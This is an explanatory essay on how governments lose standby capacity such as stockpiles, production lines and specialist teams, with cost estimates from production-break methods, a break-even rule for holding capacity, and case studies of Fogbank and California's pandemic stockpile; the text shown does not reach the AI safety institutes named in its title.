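# How standby government capacity decays between crises, what it costs to hold, and what this means for AI safety institutes

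## What standby capacity is and how governments lose it

Standby capacity is the people, stock, equipment or organisation that a government keeps so that it can act quickly in an event that may not come soon. Examples include vaccine stores, idle factories, pandemic planning offices and teams of rare specialists. It costs money every year and in most years produces no benefit that a budget official can measure. Governments often build it after a disaster and lose it in the quiet years that follow, sometimes without deciding to.

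A fire station is an everyday example of standby capacity. A town pays a crew to be on duty every night, though on most nights there is no fire. *System stress indicators*, an American fire-service document, defines unit-hour utilisation as the share of its in-service minutes that a crew spends on incidents. A figure of 10% would be poor for a factory, but a fire chief should worry about a figure near 100%, because no engine would be free for the next caller. The town is paying for availability, and it can buy more or less of it. In England, Humberside Fire and Rescue Service's *The Availability of Our Fire Stations* requires full-time engines to be available 100% of the time, the first engine at an on-call station 95% and the second on-call engine 80%.

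The same station also shows why capacity is easier to give up than to regain. According to IAFC, the American fire chiefs' association, a new fire engine used to take 8 to 18 months to arrive and now takes three to four years. A town that sells an engine in a quiet year and changes its mind a month later would have to wait years for a new one.

### Five kinds of capacity

| Kind | What the government holds | How it usually runs down |
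|---|---|---|
| Stock | Goods in a warehouse, such as vaccines, masks or shells | The goods expire, or go out and nobody reorders them |
| Production line | Machines, workers and suppliers able to make more | Workers leave and suppliers turn to other customers |
| Specialist team | People with a skill that few others have | Members retire or take other jobs before they have trained successors |
| Coordinating office | A small staff with the standing to make agencies work together | The office loses its rank, its head or its access to decision-makers |
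| Advisory body | Analysts who explain new problems to those who must decide | The body loses its budget, or its readers |

Real arrangements combine these types of capacity. A stockpile of masks needs a team that knows how to ship them and, in a long emergency, a factory to resupply it. For a budget, the most important difference between the types is how easily an outsider can check that the capacity still exists. An auditor can count the shells in a warehouse, but a coordinating office's payroll gives little indication of whether cabinet departments would still answer the office's calls.

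### Cold, warm and full-rate

A capacity can be at full rate, warm or cold. A warm capacity keeps working at a low level, like a missile line that makes a few rounds a month, and a cold one has shut down. To stay warm, a line or team must work at or above its minimum sustaining rate, the lowest rate at which it keeps its workers, suppliers and skills. A line running below that rate still looks warm from outside, but it is losing workers, suppliers or skills and heading toward shutdown.

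The holding cost is the annual cost of keeping a capacity usable while nobody needs it. The restart cost is the cost of rebuilding it after it has lapsed. Part of the restart cost comes from learning loss, the share of efficiency gained through experience that disappears during a break in work. The restart cost excludes the harm done while the capacity is missing, which can be far larger and is much harder to estimate.

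Keeping capacity in the cold state costs money, as a uranium plant in Ohio shows. In June 2000 the United States Enrichment Corporation, a newly privatised company that leased the government's enrichment plants, announced that it would close the one at Portsmouth within a year. The Department of Energy wanted to be able to reopen the plant if the country's supply of enriched uranium failed. GAO's *USEC Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant "Cold Standby" Plan* (2001), a legal opinion from the audit agency of Congress, describes the department's plan to keep part of the plant ready for five years and to retain many of the operators, maintenance workers and support staff.

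The U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Cold Standby Program at the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (2003) found that the program's expected cost had risen from $210 million for four years to $399 million for five, or from about $52 million to about $80 million a year. Up to $61 million of the increase went on removing uranium deposits from the equipment, which was not strictly a holding cost because it would also make the plant cheaper to dismantle. But an estimated $90 million came from overheads, in part because the company had wrongly assumed that other activities at the site would share them.

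The money did not buy a quick restart either. The dates in the audit imply that production would have resumed about two years after an order to reopen, and the department noted that a restart would become harder and costlier the longer the standby lasted. Thousands of specialised pieces of equipment would have to be made to work again, and only the company knew how to do it. That left the department in a weak bargaining position, and two years after issuing a temporary contract it still had no final one. Meanwhile, the technology meant to replace the plant had slipped from 2008 to 2011. Keeping the plant on standby for those three extra years would have cost another $220 million.

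### The American budget year

A holding cost recurs every year, so whether a government pays it depends on how it makes its yearly budget. The US Congress uses two kinds of law. An authorisation permits a body or programme to exist and sets its duties. An appropriation funds it, usually for one fiscal year (1 October to 30 September), though Congress can also provide money that lasts several years or until the agency has spent it.

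Congress can pass either law without the other. Saturno's *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (2023) explains that House and Senate rules, not the Constitution, call for authorising a programme before funding it. Congress can therefore keep funding a programme after its authorisation expires. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) counted 1,447 authorisations of funding that had expired before fiscal 2026 began, and linked 512 of them to $494 billion in funding for that year.

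The reverse case is more dangerous for a standby body: Congress may give an authorised programme less than the authorising law envisaged, or nothing at all. Saturno points out that even a law authorising "not less than" a certain sum does not oblige Congress to provide it. The body still has its legal duties without the money, and it generally cannot use money from another account to carry them out. The Department of Energy met a limit of this sort at Portsmouth, where it intended to pay for the standby plan from $725 million in a fund left over from when the company was government-owned. GAO concluded that the law let the fund cover privatisation expenses and some environmental clean-up, but not the expense of keeping a plant ready years after the sale.

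Even if Congress gives a body the same amount every year, inflation reduces the work it can fund. At 3% inflation, $100 million buys only about $74 million worth of the original work after ten years. Most standby teams spend heavily on salaries, so a government can hide this loss for a while by freezing pay, which lets a flat budget cover the same number of posts. Heckman (2026), in *Shutdown threat lifted as House passes stopgap spending bill*, reported a presidential plan to freeze most federal pay at 2026 levels from January 2027. A freeze also widens the gap between government salaries and private offers, so the body is likely to keep its posts but attract weaker candidates to fill them.

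Congress also rarely passes all its regular funding bills on time. *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2022) found that it had enacted them all before the fiscal year began only four times since 1977, most recently for fiscal year 1997. It usually fills the gap with a continuing resolution, a temporary law that extends funding, normally at the previous year's rate. Most of these laws forbid agencies to start new programmes. Congress can write in exceptions, known as anomalies, for programmes that cannot operate with the previous year's funding or rules.

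Under this arrangement, a body already in the budget keeps its money by default, which helps preserve standby capacity, but a new or growing body is at a disadvantage. GAO's *Defense Budget* (2026) reports that continuing resolutions limit increases in the production of weapons and munitions, and that the Defense Department has worked under them in all but 12 of the last 49 fiscal years. Of the 74 acquisition programmes in its survey, 36 reported effects on their schedules. Officials at one Texas base said a maintenance contract first estimated at $579,000 came back at $1,445,000 after the delay. These are officials' own accounts from a sample that GAO did not design to represent the whole department, and GAO says that in many cases the data do not allow a precise measure of the effects. Three civilian departments in GAO's *Federal Budget* reported milder effects, with slower hiring and more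 paperwork but no major disruption to services. Slower hiring still hurts a specialist team, because its members keep resigning at the usual rate while their replacements are delayed.

If a continuing resolution expires and nothing replaces it, funding lapses and the affected agencies must stop most of their work. The Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* reports that in fiscal 2026 health programmes ran mostly at the 2025 rate until 30 January, then entered the year's second lapse, and received full-year funding on 3 February, a third of the way through the fiscal year.

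Fiscal 2027 has started in much the same way. By 30 November 2026 none of the twelve regular bills had become law, and the stopgap was due to expire on 11 December. The White House budget office was already asking for anomalies, or exceptions, in a further resolution to last until 31 March, according to the law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). The requests included an extra $2 billion for NASA's Moon programme and more than $20 billion for submarines. A small standby office that needs an exception has to get it into the same bill as these requests.

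The remaining kind of money is the emergency supplemental, an extra appropriation that Congress usually makes for urgent, unplanned needs. It tends to be large, and agencies can normally use it at once, but it comes after the event. In November 2026 the Transportation Secretary asked for $50.1 billion to overhaul air traffic control. *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, places the formal request just after a technical failure had grounded flights nationwide. Senior members of Congress wanted a briefing on the cause before they would approve anything. A supplemental can cover the full restart cost without shortening the restart time.

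### Four ways to lose it

Atrophy is the loss of capacity through disuse, expiry or departures, without any decision to end it. It doesn't show in a budget, where the programme's funding is the same as last year or slightly higher and is spent as planned. Budgets record what a government spends, and nobody tests what that spending could deliver until an emergency or a serious exercise. A team of twenty that has replaced its five most experienced members with beginners has the same headcount and may even cost less.

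A government can lose standby capacity by using a stockpile successfully and then not refilling it. Taking goods out of a warehouse requires no new appropriation, but replacing them does. The year in which a stockpile empties can therefore look inexpensive, and the budget doesn't show the loss until someone requests a refill. Even when everyone knows about the shortage, the refill has to compete with whatever else is in dispute. *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*, in International Business Times UK, reported that senators in late 2026 were discussing how to replenish Pentagon munitions stocks while restricting money for further offensive operations against Iran, but had reached no agreement. A war at least draws attention to empty depots, whereas managers of a store of antidotes or spare transformers may not discover a shortage until the day they next need it.

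A cut is much easier to see. Somebody decides to defund or close the capacity, the budget line shrinks or disappears, and it is clear who made the decision and when. Opponents can at least argue about it beforehand. The body's status can still be unclear afterwards, because it may continue to exist in law without an appropriation, as Congress's Office of Technology Assessment has since 1995.

Absorption also begins with a decision, but it is harder to trace. A larger unit takes in a smaller one, often with all its staff and money, and the smaller unit loses rank or focus. Its head now reports to someone two levels down from the top, and its staff spend their days on the larger unit's business. This happened to the White House pandemic office in 2018. The change is hard to follow in American budgets because Congress typically votes one lump sum for everything in an account. The finer detail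 is often in committee reports, which, as Saturno and Lynch note, agencies tend to follow but are not generally legally required to. Once a unit has no budget line of its own, the budget no longer shows whether its funding has fallen. Officials who defend a merger can truthfully say that they cut nothing. The merger may not even reduce capacity, because a merged team has real work to do in quiet years and may stay better practised than one that sits waiting. That depends on whether the staff could still drop that work in an emergency, and on whether anyone senior would listen to them.

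A government that wants to avoid these losses has to decide what to keep, at what level, and how to pay for it. It can calculate part of the answer using the break-even probability, which is the yearly chance of need above which holding a capacity costs less than letting it lapse. The rest has to come from experience, mainly with weapons production lines, the Strategic National Stockpile of medical supplies, the White House pandemic office and the Office of Technology Assessment. Governments now face the same choice about the AI safety institutes they have set up since 2023 to test advanced AI models.

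## Estimating how fast idle capacity decays

To compare holding a capacity with rebuilding it, a government has to estimate how much would be left after a year or two of disuse. Factories offer the best evidence, because many record the labour used for each unit. If a line stops for six months and its next unit takes a third more hours than the earlier trend implied, the extra hours measure how much the line lost.

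### The Anderlohr method

The standard way to predict such a loss comes from George Anderlohr's 1969 article "What Production Breaks Cost". *An Upgrade to Anderlohr's* (Miller, 2019) explains that Anderlohr split a factory's learning into five elements. Personnel learning falls when workers forget procedures or untrained people replace those who left. Supervisory learning falls when supervisors transfer or no longer know the job well enough to guide anyone. Continuity of production is the physical arrangement of the line, which managers may have moved or may need to rearrange for a new crew. Tooling breaks, wears out or goes missing. Methods, meaning the working procedures, usually suffer least, provided somebody wrote them down.

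The estimator gives each element a weight, so that the weights total 100%, and then judges what share of the learning in each element the break has destroyed. Multiplying each weight by its loss and adding up the results gives the overall loss. GAO's *Production Rate Effects and Breaks in Production*, part of the audit agency's guide to cost estimating, works through a six-month break:

| Element | Weight | Learning lost | Contribution to total |
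|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 30% | 51% | 15.3 points |
| Supervisory | 20% | 19% | 3.8 points |
| Continuity of production | 20% | 50% | 10.0 points |
| Tooling | 15% | 5% | 0.75 points |
| Methods | 15% | 7% | 1.05 points |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **30.9%** |

Personnel accounts for half of the total loss and continuity for about a third. Tooling and methods together contribute less than two percentage points, so a manager who kept every machine and manual but let the crew go would prevent only about 6% of the loss. Keeping enough of the crew to halve the personnel loss would reduce the total loss to about 23%.

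These percentages are illustrative, and in real use they are mostly judgement. If the estimator raised the personnel weight to 40% and lowered tooling and methods to 10% each, the same break would destroy 35% of the learning. There are also few past breaks to check the judgement against. *How Green Was My Labor* (Johnstone, 2024) notes that production gaps do so much damage that planners go out of their way to avoid them.

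### Turning lost learning into cost

A second calculation, the retrograde method, converts the loss into a price. It uses a learning curve, which describes how unit cost falls as a factory makes more units. On an 80% curve, each doubling of the number built cuts the unit cost by 20%. If the first unit costs 100, the second costs 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth about 51. Unit X costs 100 × X^b, where b is ln 0.8 / ln 2, or about −0.32.

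In GAO's example, a production line stops after 10 units. The example does not specify a learning curve, so the 80% slope and the first-unit cost of 100 are assumptions here. Without a break, unit 11 would have cost about 46. Adding the 30.9% penalty raises that to about 60. Unit 5 also cost about 60, so the estimator assumes that the line restarts at that point and moves down the same curve again. The next ten units then cost about 495 in total, instead of about 417 without the break. The extra 19% covers only the learning loss, not the cost of hiring people, repairing machines and finding suppliers again.

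The method has an ambiguity that can matter more than the choice of weights. GAO applies the 30.9% to the cost of the next unit but also describes it as the share of past learning that the break destroyed. Past learning is the saving since the first unit, and *Closed Form Solution for the Production Break Retrograde Method* (Hamilton, 2012) has a separate term for it. In the example above, the line had saved about 54 by unit 11, and losing 30.9% of that saving would put the next unit at 63 instead of 60, a small difference. For a line that had already built 100 units, however, GAO's rule implies a restart near unit 44, while the other reading implies a restart near unit 11.

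The error can also be in the opposite direction. In Hamilton's own example, a labour dispute stops a production line for six months after 15 units. The line is on a shallower 90% curve and loses 29% of its learning. If the curve describes the cost of each unit, GAO's rule puts the line back at about unit 3, while the other reading puts it back only to about unit 6. *A Closed-Form Solution for the Production-Break Retrograde Method* acknowledges apparent anomalies in both Anderlohr's procedure and GAO's version. It adds that Anderlohr worked largely with curves of the average cost of all units so far, not the cost of each one. An estimate from this method is therefore of little use unless it states the type of curve and what the percentage applies to.

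### What production records show

Economists have tried to measure forgetting directly from production records. They treat experience as a stock that grows with each unit built and shrinks by a fixed proportion every month:

experience this month = δ × experience last month + last month's output

If δ is 1, the factory loses no experience, and a ship built three years ago counts as much toward that experience as one built last month. If δ is 0.96, the factory loses 4% of its experience each month and has 61% left after a year without production. It would have 89% left after that year if δ were 0.99, and only 28% if δ were 0.90.

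Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) introduced this approach in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, using records from American shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels of the Second World War. They concluded that knowledge gained through production depreciates rapidly, and that the number of ships a yard has built greatly overstates the knowledge it retains.

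*Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) uses better data for estimating forgetting. Lockheed provided the labour hours for each of the 250 L-1011 airliners it built between 1970 and 1984. Yearly output varied between 4 and 42 aircraft, which makes forgetting easier to separate from slow learning than it is with military orders, which tend to be steadier. Labour hours per aircraft fell along a normal learning curve until aircraft 112, which took 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first took. They then rose to another peak at aircraft 181, in March 1980.

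A standard learning curve fitted the first 112 aircraft well but could not explain the rise. Benkard tested several other explanations, including a strike in late 1977, and they did little better. Allowing for forgetting removed more than three-quarters of the variation the standard model left unexplained. His preferred estimate of δ, which also allowed for a change of model, was 0.96, which would leave 61% of experience after an idle year. The shipyard estimates were much lower, so the yards Argote and colleagues studied would have kept well under 61%.

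Benkard's results provide a rough check on GAO's example. He found that doubling experience cut labour by 35% to 40%. Six months at a δ of 0.96 leaves 78% of the experience, which implies 16% to 20% more labour on the next aircraft, compared with 31% in GAO's example. After a full year the increase would be 36% to 43%. But Lockheed never stopped the line, and a complete stop would probably do more harm, because the whole crew would leave and the tooling would sit idle.

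The same equation implies that warm capacity also loses efficiency when it runs at a reduced rate. At a constant rate of output, experience settles at the level where each month's production replaces that month's forgetting, which is 25 months' worth of output when δ is 0.96. If a line's output drops to a quarter of its old rate, its experience therefore falls towards a quarter of its old level, covering half the distance in about 17 months. On Benkard's learning rates, each unit would eventually take 2.4 to 2.8 times as much labour as before. Such a line may still be worth keeping because it retains some people who know the work, but planners will underestimate its cost if they assume it will stay as efficient as it was at full rate.

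### Why the estimates disagree

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-examined the wartime shipyards using primary records from the National Archives. He found much less forgetting than earlier studies of the same episode had, and possibly none. Such different results from one episode seriously challenge the idea of a general forgetting rate.

Part of the disagreement comes from the quality of the data. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, had already shown that estimates of learning in these yards changed once he included investment in equipment. If a yard installs better cranes while building more ships, a model that omits the cranes may overstate the effect of recent experience. Older experience then looks less valuable, as if the yard had forgotten it. Thompson also found that the yards had achieved some of their productivity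 gains at the expense of quality.

Switching to a more complicated product can also look like lost skill. If a yard starts building a more complicated ship and the data treat all ships as alike, the extra hours look like forgetting. Thompson's records let him control for the mix of ships. Benkard dealt with the same problem on the L-1011, where Lockheed introduced a shorter model, the -500, while labour hours were rising. He estimated that only about 70% of production tasks overlapped between the old and new models, and that ignoring the difference made forgetting look faster than it was.

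A government planning a restart must still pay for a change of product, though, however that cost is classified. After ten years, it will rarely want exactly the same product, and modern safety rules may forbid the old process. Johnstone (2025) points out in *Trouble With the Curve* that an engineering change can affect any or all of Anderlohr's five elements. If the government plans to restart with a new version, an estimate based on a break between identical units will be too low.

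Staff turnover is the remaining explanation, and the one managers can do the most about. At Lockheed, a union agreement gave senior workers first claim on better jobs and let them take junior colleagues' jobs during layoffs. In the industry, filling one vacancy could move as many as ten people into new positions. So the firm could lose experience even if no individual forgot anything, and a factory with a more stable workforce might lose much less.

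*On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (Brachet and David, 2011) used ambulance company records to separate the effect of staff leaving from the fading of skills among those who stayed. It found organisational forgetting, caused in part by a sizeable loss of skill. Low turnover is therefore not enough to protect a standby team whose members rarely practise.

This evidence does not support applying the same 4% monthly loss to other organisations. For a team with stable staff, regular work and an unchanged task, an annual loss near zero is plausible, given Thompson's finding. Where layoffs and redesign are likely, Benkard's 39% a year is a reasonable starting point, though the true loss could be higher. If the two rates would lead to different decisions about holding the capacity, the planner needs the organisation's own turnover and practice records.

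### How individuals lose skills

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur et al., 1998) pooled 189 results from 53 articles on how trained people lose skills they stop practising. It found almost no loss immediately after training, but after more than a year without use, performance had dropped by 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a person who began in the middle of the group would by then perform at about the group's original 8th percentile.

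Performance declined more on cognitive tasks and tasks that depend on accuracy than on physical tasks and tasks that depend on speed. This is a problem for standby teams, whose work is often diagnosis, analysis or careful measurement. But the figures do not convert into labour hours or money, and they don't show how quickly a former expert would recover with practice. A rusty team may need a few weeks of exercises, whereas a team that has lost its members has to recruit and train new ones.

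### Fogbank and the knowledge nobody wrote down

Manuals are the cheapest part of a capacity to keep, and losing methods hardly matters in GAO's six-month example. Over longer gaps it can matter a great deal, as the United States discovered with Fogbank, a classified material in some of its nuclear warheads. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, needed more Fogbank to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. But the plant that made Fogbank at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee had closed after the last production runs.

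When the refurbishment programme began in 2000, NNSA listed Fogbank among its highest risks. GAO reported in 2009 that the agency had kept few records of the process from the 1980s and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant remained of the old facilities. NNSA had a sensible plan to build a new facility early enough to allow two years of relearning, test the process in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute material. But the new facility opened about a year late, and NNSA did not use the pilot plant as planned and turned to the substitute only late in the programme.

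Engineers rebuilt the process from what historical records existed. According to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which draws on a 2009 article in a Los Alamos weapons journal, the new process made a purer material than the old one, but the warhead needed an impurity that the old process had left in. Evidently the records had not identified that impurity as essential. The engineers had to change the process so that the new Fogbank was as impure as the original.

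The Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* reports that NNSA had tentative success making Fogbank in March 2007, but that problems appeared in the final tests and another effort failed after the agency made Fogbank a top priority in September. NNSA solved the problem in 2008, about eight years after it decided to resume production. According to GAO, addressing the production problems cost $69 million, and the first refurbished warhead came a year late.

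NNSA disputes part of this account. In an August 2009 Q&A, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reproduces in *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied that it had lost the recipe or forgotten how to make the material. It blamed the ordinary difficulty of building a complex production capability from scratch, though it admitted that the departure of experienced staff had made the task harder. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because an organisation can have a recipe without knowing which of its accidental features matter, and may find out only by making and testing the product.

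The weapons laboratories now put more deliberate effort into keeping such knowledge. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes new ways of teaching weapons work and a research centre that preserves weapons knowledge. The laboratory has also benefited from rehiring people. Frank Gibbs, who worked at the Rocky Flats plant until it closed in 2005, returned to Los Alamos in 2018 with experience of making pits, the plutonium cores of warheads. The laboratory records that he retired in October 2021, so others had about three years to learn from him in person.

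### Taking an inventory

A government office can estimate how fast its capacity decays without a full production history. It can list the assets it would need on the first day of an emergency, then record each year how much of each it has lost. The table adapts Anderlohr's elements to standby capacity and adds suppliers and stock. Several of the signs in the table come from GAO's *End-of-Production Adjustments*, which describes how costs rise when a production line is about to close.

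| Asset | Yearly loss to record | Sign that the loss has begun |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled staff | Share of people with real experience of the task who left | The most experienced people transfer to other programmes |
| Supervisors | Share of those who had led the work at full rate who left | Managers take longer to notice and fix problems |
| Working routine | Extra time that a standard trial run takes | Other work takes over the team's space or hours |
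| Tools and equipment | Share that fails a working test | Staff strip one machine to repair another |
| Written methods | Share of steps that a newcomer cannot complete from the documents | Staff telephone a retired colleague for help |
| Suppliers | Share of essential items that no supplier will now deliver | Delivery times lengthen |
| Stock | Share that expired or went out without replacement | Orders fall behind expiry dates |

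The office should measure staff capacity by counting experienced people, not posts. If 15% of a team's experienced members leave each year, only 61% of them remain after three years.

The office should then mark any asset whose loss would stop the work altogether, and report it separately with the time needed to replace it. Anderlohr's weighted sum understates these losses because it treats every loss as a partial slowdown. With GAO's weights, losing all the written methods would reduce efficiency by only 15%, yet failing to document one impurity was enough to make a batch of Fogbank unusable.

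The best test of the whole list is a trial run that produces something usable. How often to hold one depends on how fast capacity decays. At the L-1011's rate, a production line that runs once a year could lose 39% of its experience before anyone noticed, compared with about 12% for one that runs every quarter.

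## Comparing the cost of holding with the cost of restarting

A government with an estimate of decay knows roughly how much of a capacity it would have to rebuild. To decide whether to prevent that loss, it has to compare the modest annual cost of holding the capacity with the much larger cost of restarting it, which it may never have to pay.

### The break-even rule

Holding a capacity is cheaper than letting it lapse if

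h < p × q × (R + D × c)

| Term | Meaning | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| h | Holding cost per year | Add up rent, maintenance, salaries and the replacement of whatever wears out. Leave out the original purchase price, which the government has already spent |
| p | Chance of need in any one year | Count such events over a long period |
| q | Chance that the held capacity works when called | Run exercises and working tests |
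| R | Restart cost | Get suppliers' prices, then add hiring, training and learning loss |
| D | Delay, in years | Time the path from order to use: three to four years for a fire engine, about eight for Fogbank |
| c | Harm per year of delay | Value the deaths and losses that the capacity would have prevented |

A government that lets the capacity lapse pays nothing in a quiet year. In a year of need it pays R and suffers harm at a rate of c for D years, so its average yearly cost is p × (R + D × c). A government that holds the capacity pays h every year and avoids those costs only if the capacity works, so it still faces an average of p × (1 − q) × (R + D × c) on top of h. The difference between the two averages is the right-hand side of the rule, and holding is worthwhile if h is less than that difference.

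The break-even probability is h divided by q × (R + D × c). Nobody knows p precisely, so the most practical way to use the rule is usually for an official to calculate the break-even figure and then judge whether p is likely to be higher.

The term c is the hardest to measure, so it is better to give a range than a single number. Estimates should also allow for q below 1, because some vaccine manufacturers that the US government paid to stay ready failed when it called on them.

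### California's stockpile

In 2006, with bird flu spreading abroad, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger asked California's legislature for $400 million for emergency preparedness. Lawmakers doubted that the state could sensibly spend so much in one year, according to California Healthline's *Lawmakers Approve $131 Billion State Budget*, and approved about half. The California Department of Finance's *California State Budget 2006-07* (2006) lists $18.3 million for three 200-bed mobile hospitals. It lists another $195.8 million for 3.7 million courses of antiviral drugs, 2,400 ventilators, more than 50 million masks, and equipment and planning for temporary care sites.

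Upkeep was cheap by comparison. ABC7 News reported that the supplies cost $4.1 million a year to store and maintain, and the hospitals another $1.7 million. The state stopped paying for both in 2011, when it faced a $26 billion deficit under Governor Jerry Brown. This saved $5.8 million a year, about 0.02% of the deficit. *Failure to Prepare is Endemic* (Marginal Revolution, 2020) quotes a 2020 newspaper investigation that found the same saving.

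The purchase price is less certain. The budget items total $214 million, and one of the investigation's reporters gave startup costs of "$200 million-plus" in the Center for Public Integrity's *Lance Williams details California's loss of COVID-19 medical supplies*. ABC7 News put the whole cache at $166.5 million. If R is $200 million, q is 1 and delay does no harm, the break-even probability is 5.8 / 200, or 2.9% a year, which means one need every 34 years. Using the budget total gives 2.7% and using ABC7's figure gives 3.5%, so the choice of estimate changes the result little.

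More importantly, the total combines two very different purchases. Break-even is 9.3% a year (1.7 / 18.3) for the hospitals and about 2.1% for everything else. Considering only rebuilding costs, legislators had a reasonable case for giving up the hospitals and a much weaker one for giving up the masks, drugs and ventilators.

The other terms can move the result a long way:

| Assumption | h ($ million) | q | R + D × c ($ million) | Break-even per year |
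|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported costs only | 5.8 | 1 | 200 | 2.9% |
| Half the chance of working | 5.8 | 0.5 | 200 | 5.8% |
| Delay does $200 million of harm | 5.8 | 1 | 400 | 1.5% |
| Delay does $2 billion of harm | 5.8 | 1 | 2,200 | 0.3% |
| Main supplies replaced every ten years | 16.9 | 1 | 200 | 8.5% |
| Ten-year replacement, half the chance of working, $2 billion of harm | 16.9 | 0.5 | 2,200 | 1.5% |

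The replacement figure uses prices from Schwarzenegger's original plan, as itemised in the Los Angeles Times' *Flu Preparedness Would Make State a Leader*. At about $13,900 for a ventilator, 50 cents for a mask and $53 million for the antivirals, replacing the main supplies would cost about $111 million. Spread over ten years, that adds $11.1 million to the yearly bill, nearly twice the upkeep that the state cut. If the goods lasted only five years, the break-even would be 14%. The $5.8 million therefore covered storing and servicing an ageing stock, while keeping California prepared indefinitely cost about three times as much.

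Delay harm has the opposite effect. If rebuilding takes three months, D is 0.25, and harm at a rate of $800 million a year adds $200 million. Twenty deaths would add the same amount if each life is valued at $10 million. For the hospitals, a stopgap also has a market price. In March 2020, the California governor's office announced $30 million to lease two hospital buildings for three months (*Governor Newsom Takes Action to Strengthen California's Health Care Delivery System*, 2020). If the mobile hospitals could have replaced those leases, their break-even would fall from 9.3% to 3.5%. This assumption favors the mobile hospitals, which are tents, because a leased hospital comes with plumbing, power and piped oxygen.

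Pandemics struck in 1918, 1957, 1968, 2009 and 2020, which puts the chance of need at about 5% a year, or about 4% without the mild one of 2009. California also has earthquakes, but the masks and antivirals would do little after one. A 4% chance is above the simple break-even of 2.9% but well below 8.5%, so the case for holding the whole stock indefinitely depends on the harm from delay. At 4%, with ten-year replacement and q at one half, that harm would have to reach about $650 million, or 65 deaths at $10 million each. This is a low threshold for a pandemic that killed tens of thousands of Californians, though it is hard to establish how many of them more masks or ventilators would have saved.

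### What was left in 2020

California still had part of its stockpile when Covid arrived, although the usual account is that it had thrown everything away. Healthbeat's *As California taps pandemic stockpile for bird flu, officials keep close eye* (2024) reports that the state had 21 million N95 masks to release, some of them past their expiry date. Parts of the state's three mobile hospitals had survived too. In *Augmenting Rural Hospital Capacity in California*, an interview published by ASPR TRACIE, a federal information service on health emergencies, former state officials recall dividing up the hospitals and sending the parts where they were needed. Many hospitals used the tents for emergency departments and triage.

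The rule as written assumes that a lapsed capacity is worth nothing. If the neglected stock could still do 40% of the job, holding it properly would have added only the other 60%, and the simple break-even would rise from 2.9% to 4.8%.

Full funding would not have made q equal to 1 either. The officials remember nurses as the main staff shortage and oxygen as scarce, and a warehouse of tents could supply neither. One care site in a college gymnasium started with supplies meant for mass injuries, including cots too low for the elderly patients who came. But maintenance clearly affected speed. The Sacramento Bee's *CA's mobile hospitals losing funding, time* (2012) reported that the upkeep money was meant to ensure that workers could build a 200-bed hospital in less than three days. *Save California's 'hospitals in a box'* (2011), a legislator's article in the Los Angeles Times, warned that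 without that money the hospitals would be almost useless in a disaster, because of the time needed to recalibrate equipment and update the medicines.

### Costs that the sum often omits

Obsolete equipment, unlike expired equipment, still works, but the people it was bought for no longer want it. According to the trade publication DOTmed, doctors moved during Covid towards treatments that avoided the risks of ventilators, and California ended up with 14,000 ventilators that it hardly used. An estimator can count obsolescence as a lower q or as earlier replacement, but doing both would count the same loss twice.

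The money also has other uses. If the state could have sold its stock for $50 million in 2011, keeping it cost a further $2 million a year in lost interest at 4%, which would raise the simple break-even to 3.9%. A capacity that passes the break-even test may still be worth less than something else the state could buy. The 2006 budget included $1.8 million of federal money to set up medical teams with 360 volunteers. During the pandemic, the teams' roster grew from about 200 people to about 2,200, and the teams became the main staff of the state's temporary care sites. Given the shortage of nurses, a larger roster might have been worth more than the hospitals' upkeep, which cost about as much each year as the 2006 budget provided to set up the teams.

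Closing a standby capacity also costs money, and the savings may arrive late. California planned to give its supplies to counties and charities without any funds to maintain them. The state found stopgap money to keep its three mobile hospitals for another year, and in 2013 it still had all three but no plan to maintain them, according to the Idyllwild Town Crier's *State stores emergency mobile hospitals, no funds available* (2013). Closure costs are a reason to keep a capacity, but a weak one if the government will eventually have to dispose of the goods anyway.

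Repeated restarts can be far more expensive. Governments rebuild when they fear a threat, whether or not it turns into a disaster, so they may pay R more often than they need the capacity. California bought a stockpile in 2006, defunded it in 2011 and built a much bigger one in 2020. By late 2024 it was cutting nearly $40 million over four years from a $175 million stockpile budget, Healthbeat reports.

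Rebuilding during a crisis also raises R above any estimate based on prices in a calm year. States spent more than $7 billion in a few months of 2020 on protective gear, ventilators and other scarce devices, in what Fortune (2023) describes as a seller's market. New York paid $453 million that year for nearly 250,000 pieces of medical equipment and used three of them during the emergency, according to a state audit reported in NY1's *Audit* (2025). Much of what remains is already decaying. The maintenance contract ended in December 2023, and 4,036 items were overdue for servicing a year later, according to BK Reader's *NY Spent $452M on Medical Equipment During Pandemic That Went Unused*.

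### The stockpiles nobody remembers

California's 2011 decision to cut its mobile hospitals is famous because a pandemic came nine years later. If the next pandemic had come in 2050, few people would now know about the hospitals, and the cut might look sensible. An estimate of p based only on cuts that governments regretted will therefore be too high. A fair estimate also has to include capacity that governments held for decades without using and capacity that they closed without harm.

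The United States had such a stockpile during the Cold War. *Emergency Medical Response Capability Analysis* (Anderson, 1982), a study for the Federal Emergency Management Agency, describes about 3,000 "packaged disaster hospitals", each with 200 beds and enough supplies for 30 days. They were meant mainly for survivors of a nuclear attack. The government had spent $205 million on its medical stockpile by the end of fiscal 1957. Between 1962 and 1972 it requested another $166 million for emergency health work but received only $87 million, and nothing in two of those years. A reorganisation in 1968 moved the responsible division far down the hierarchy, and the government dismantled it in 1973. By 1982 the stockpile was gone, apart from some quinine, quinidine and opium.

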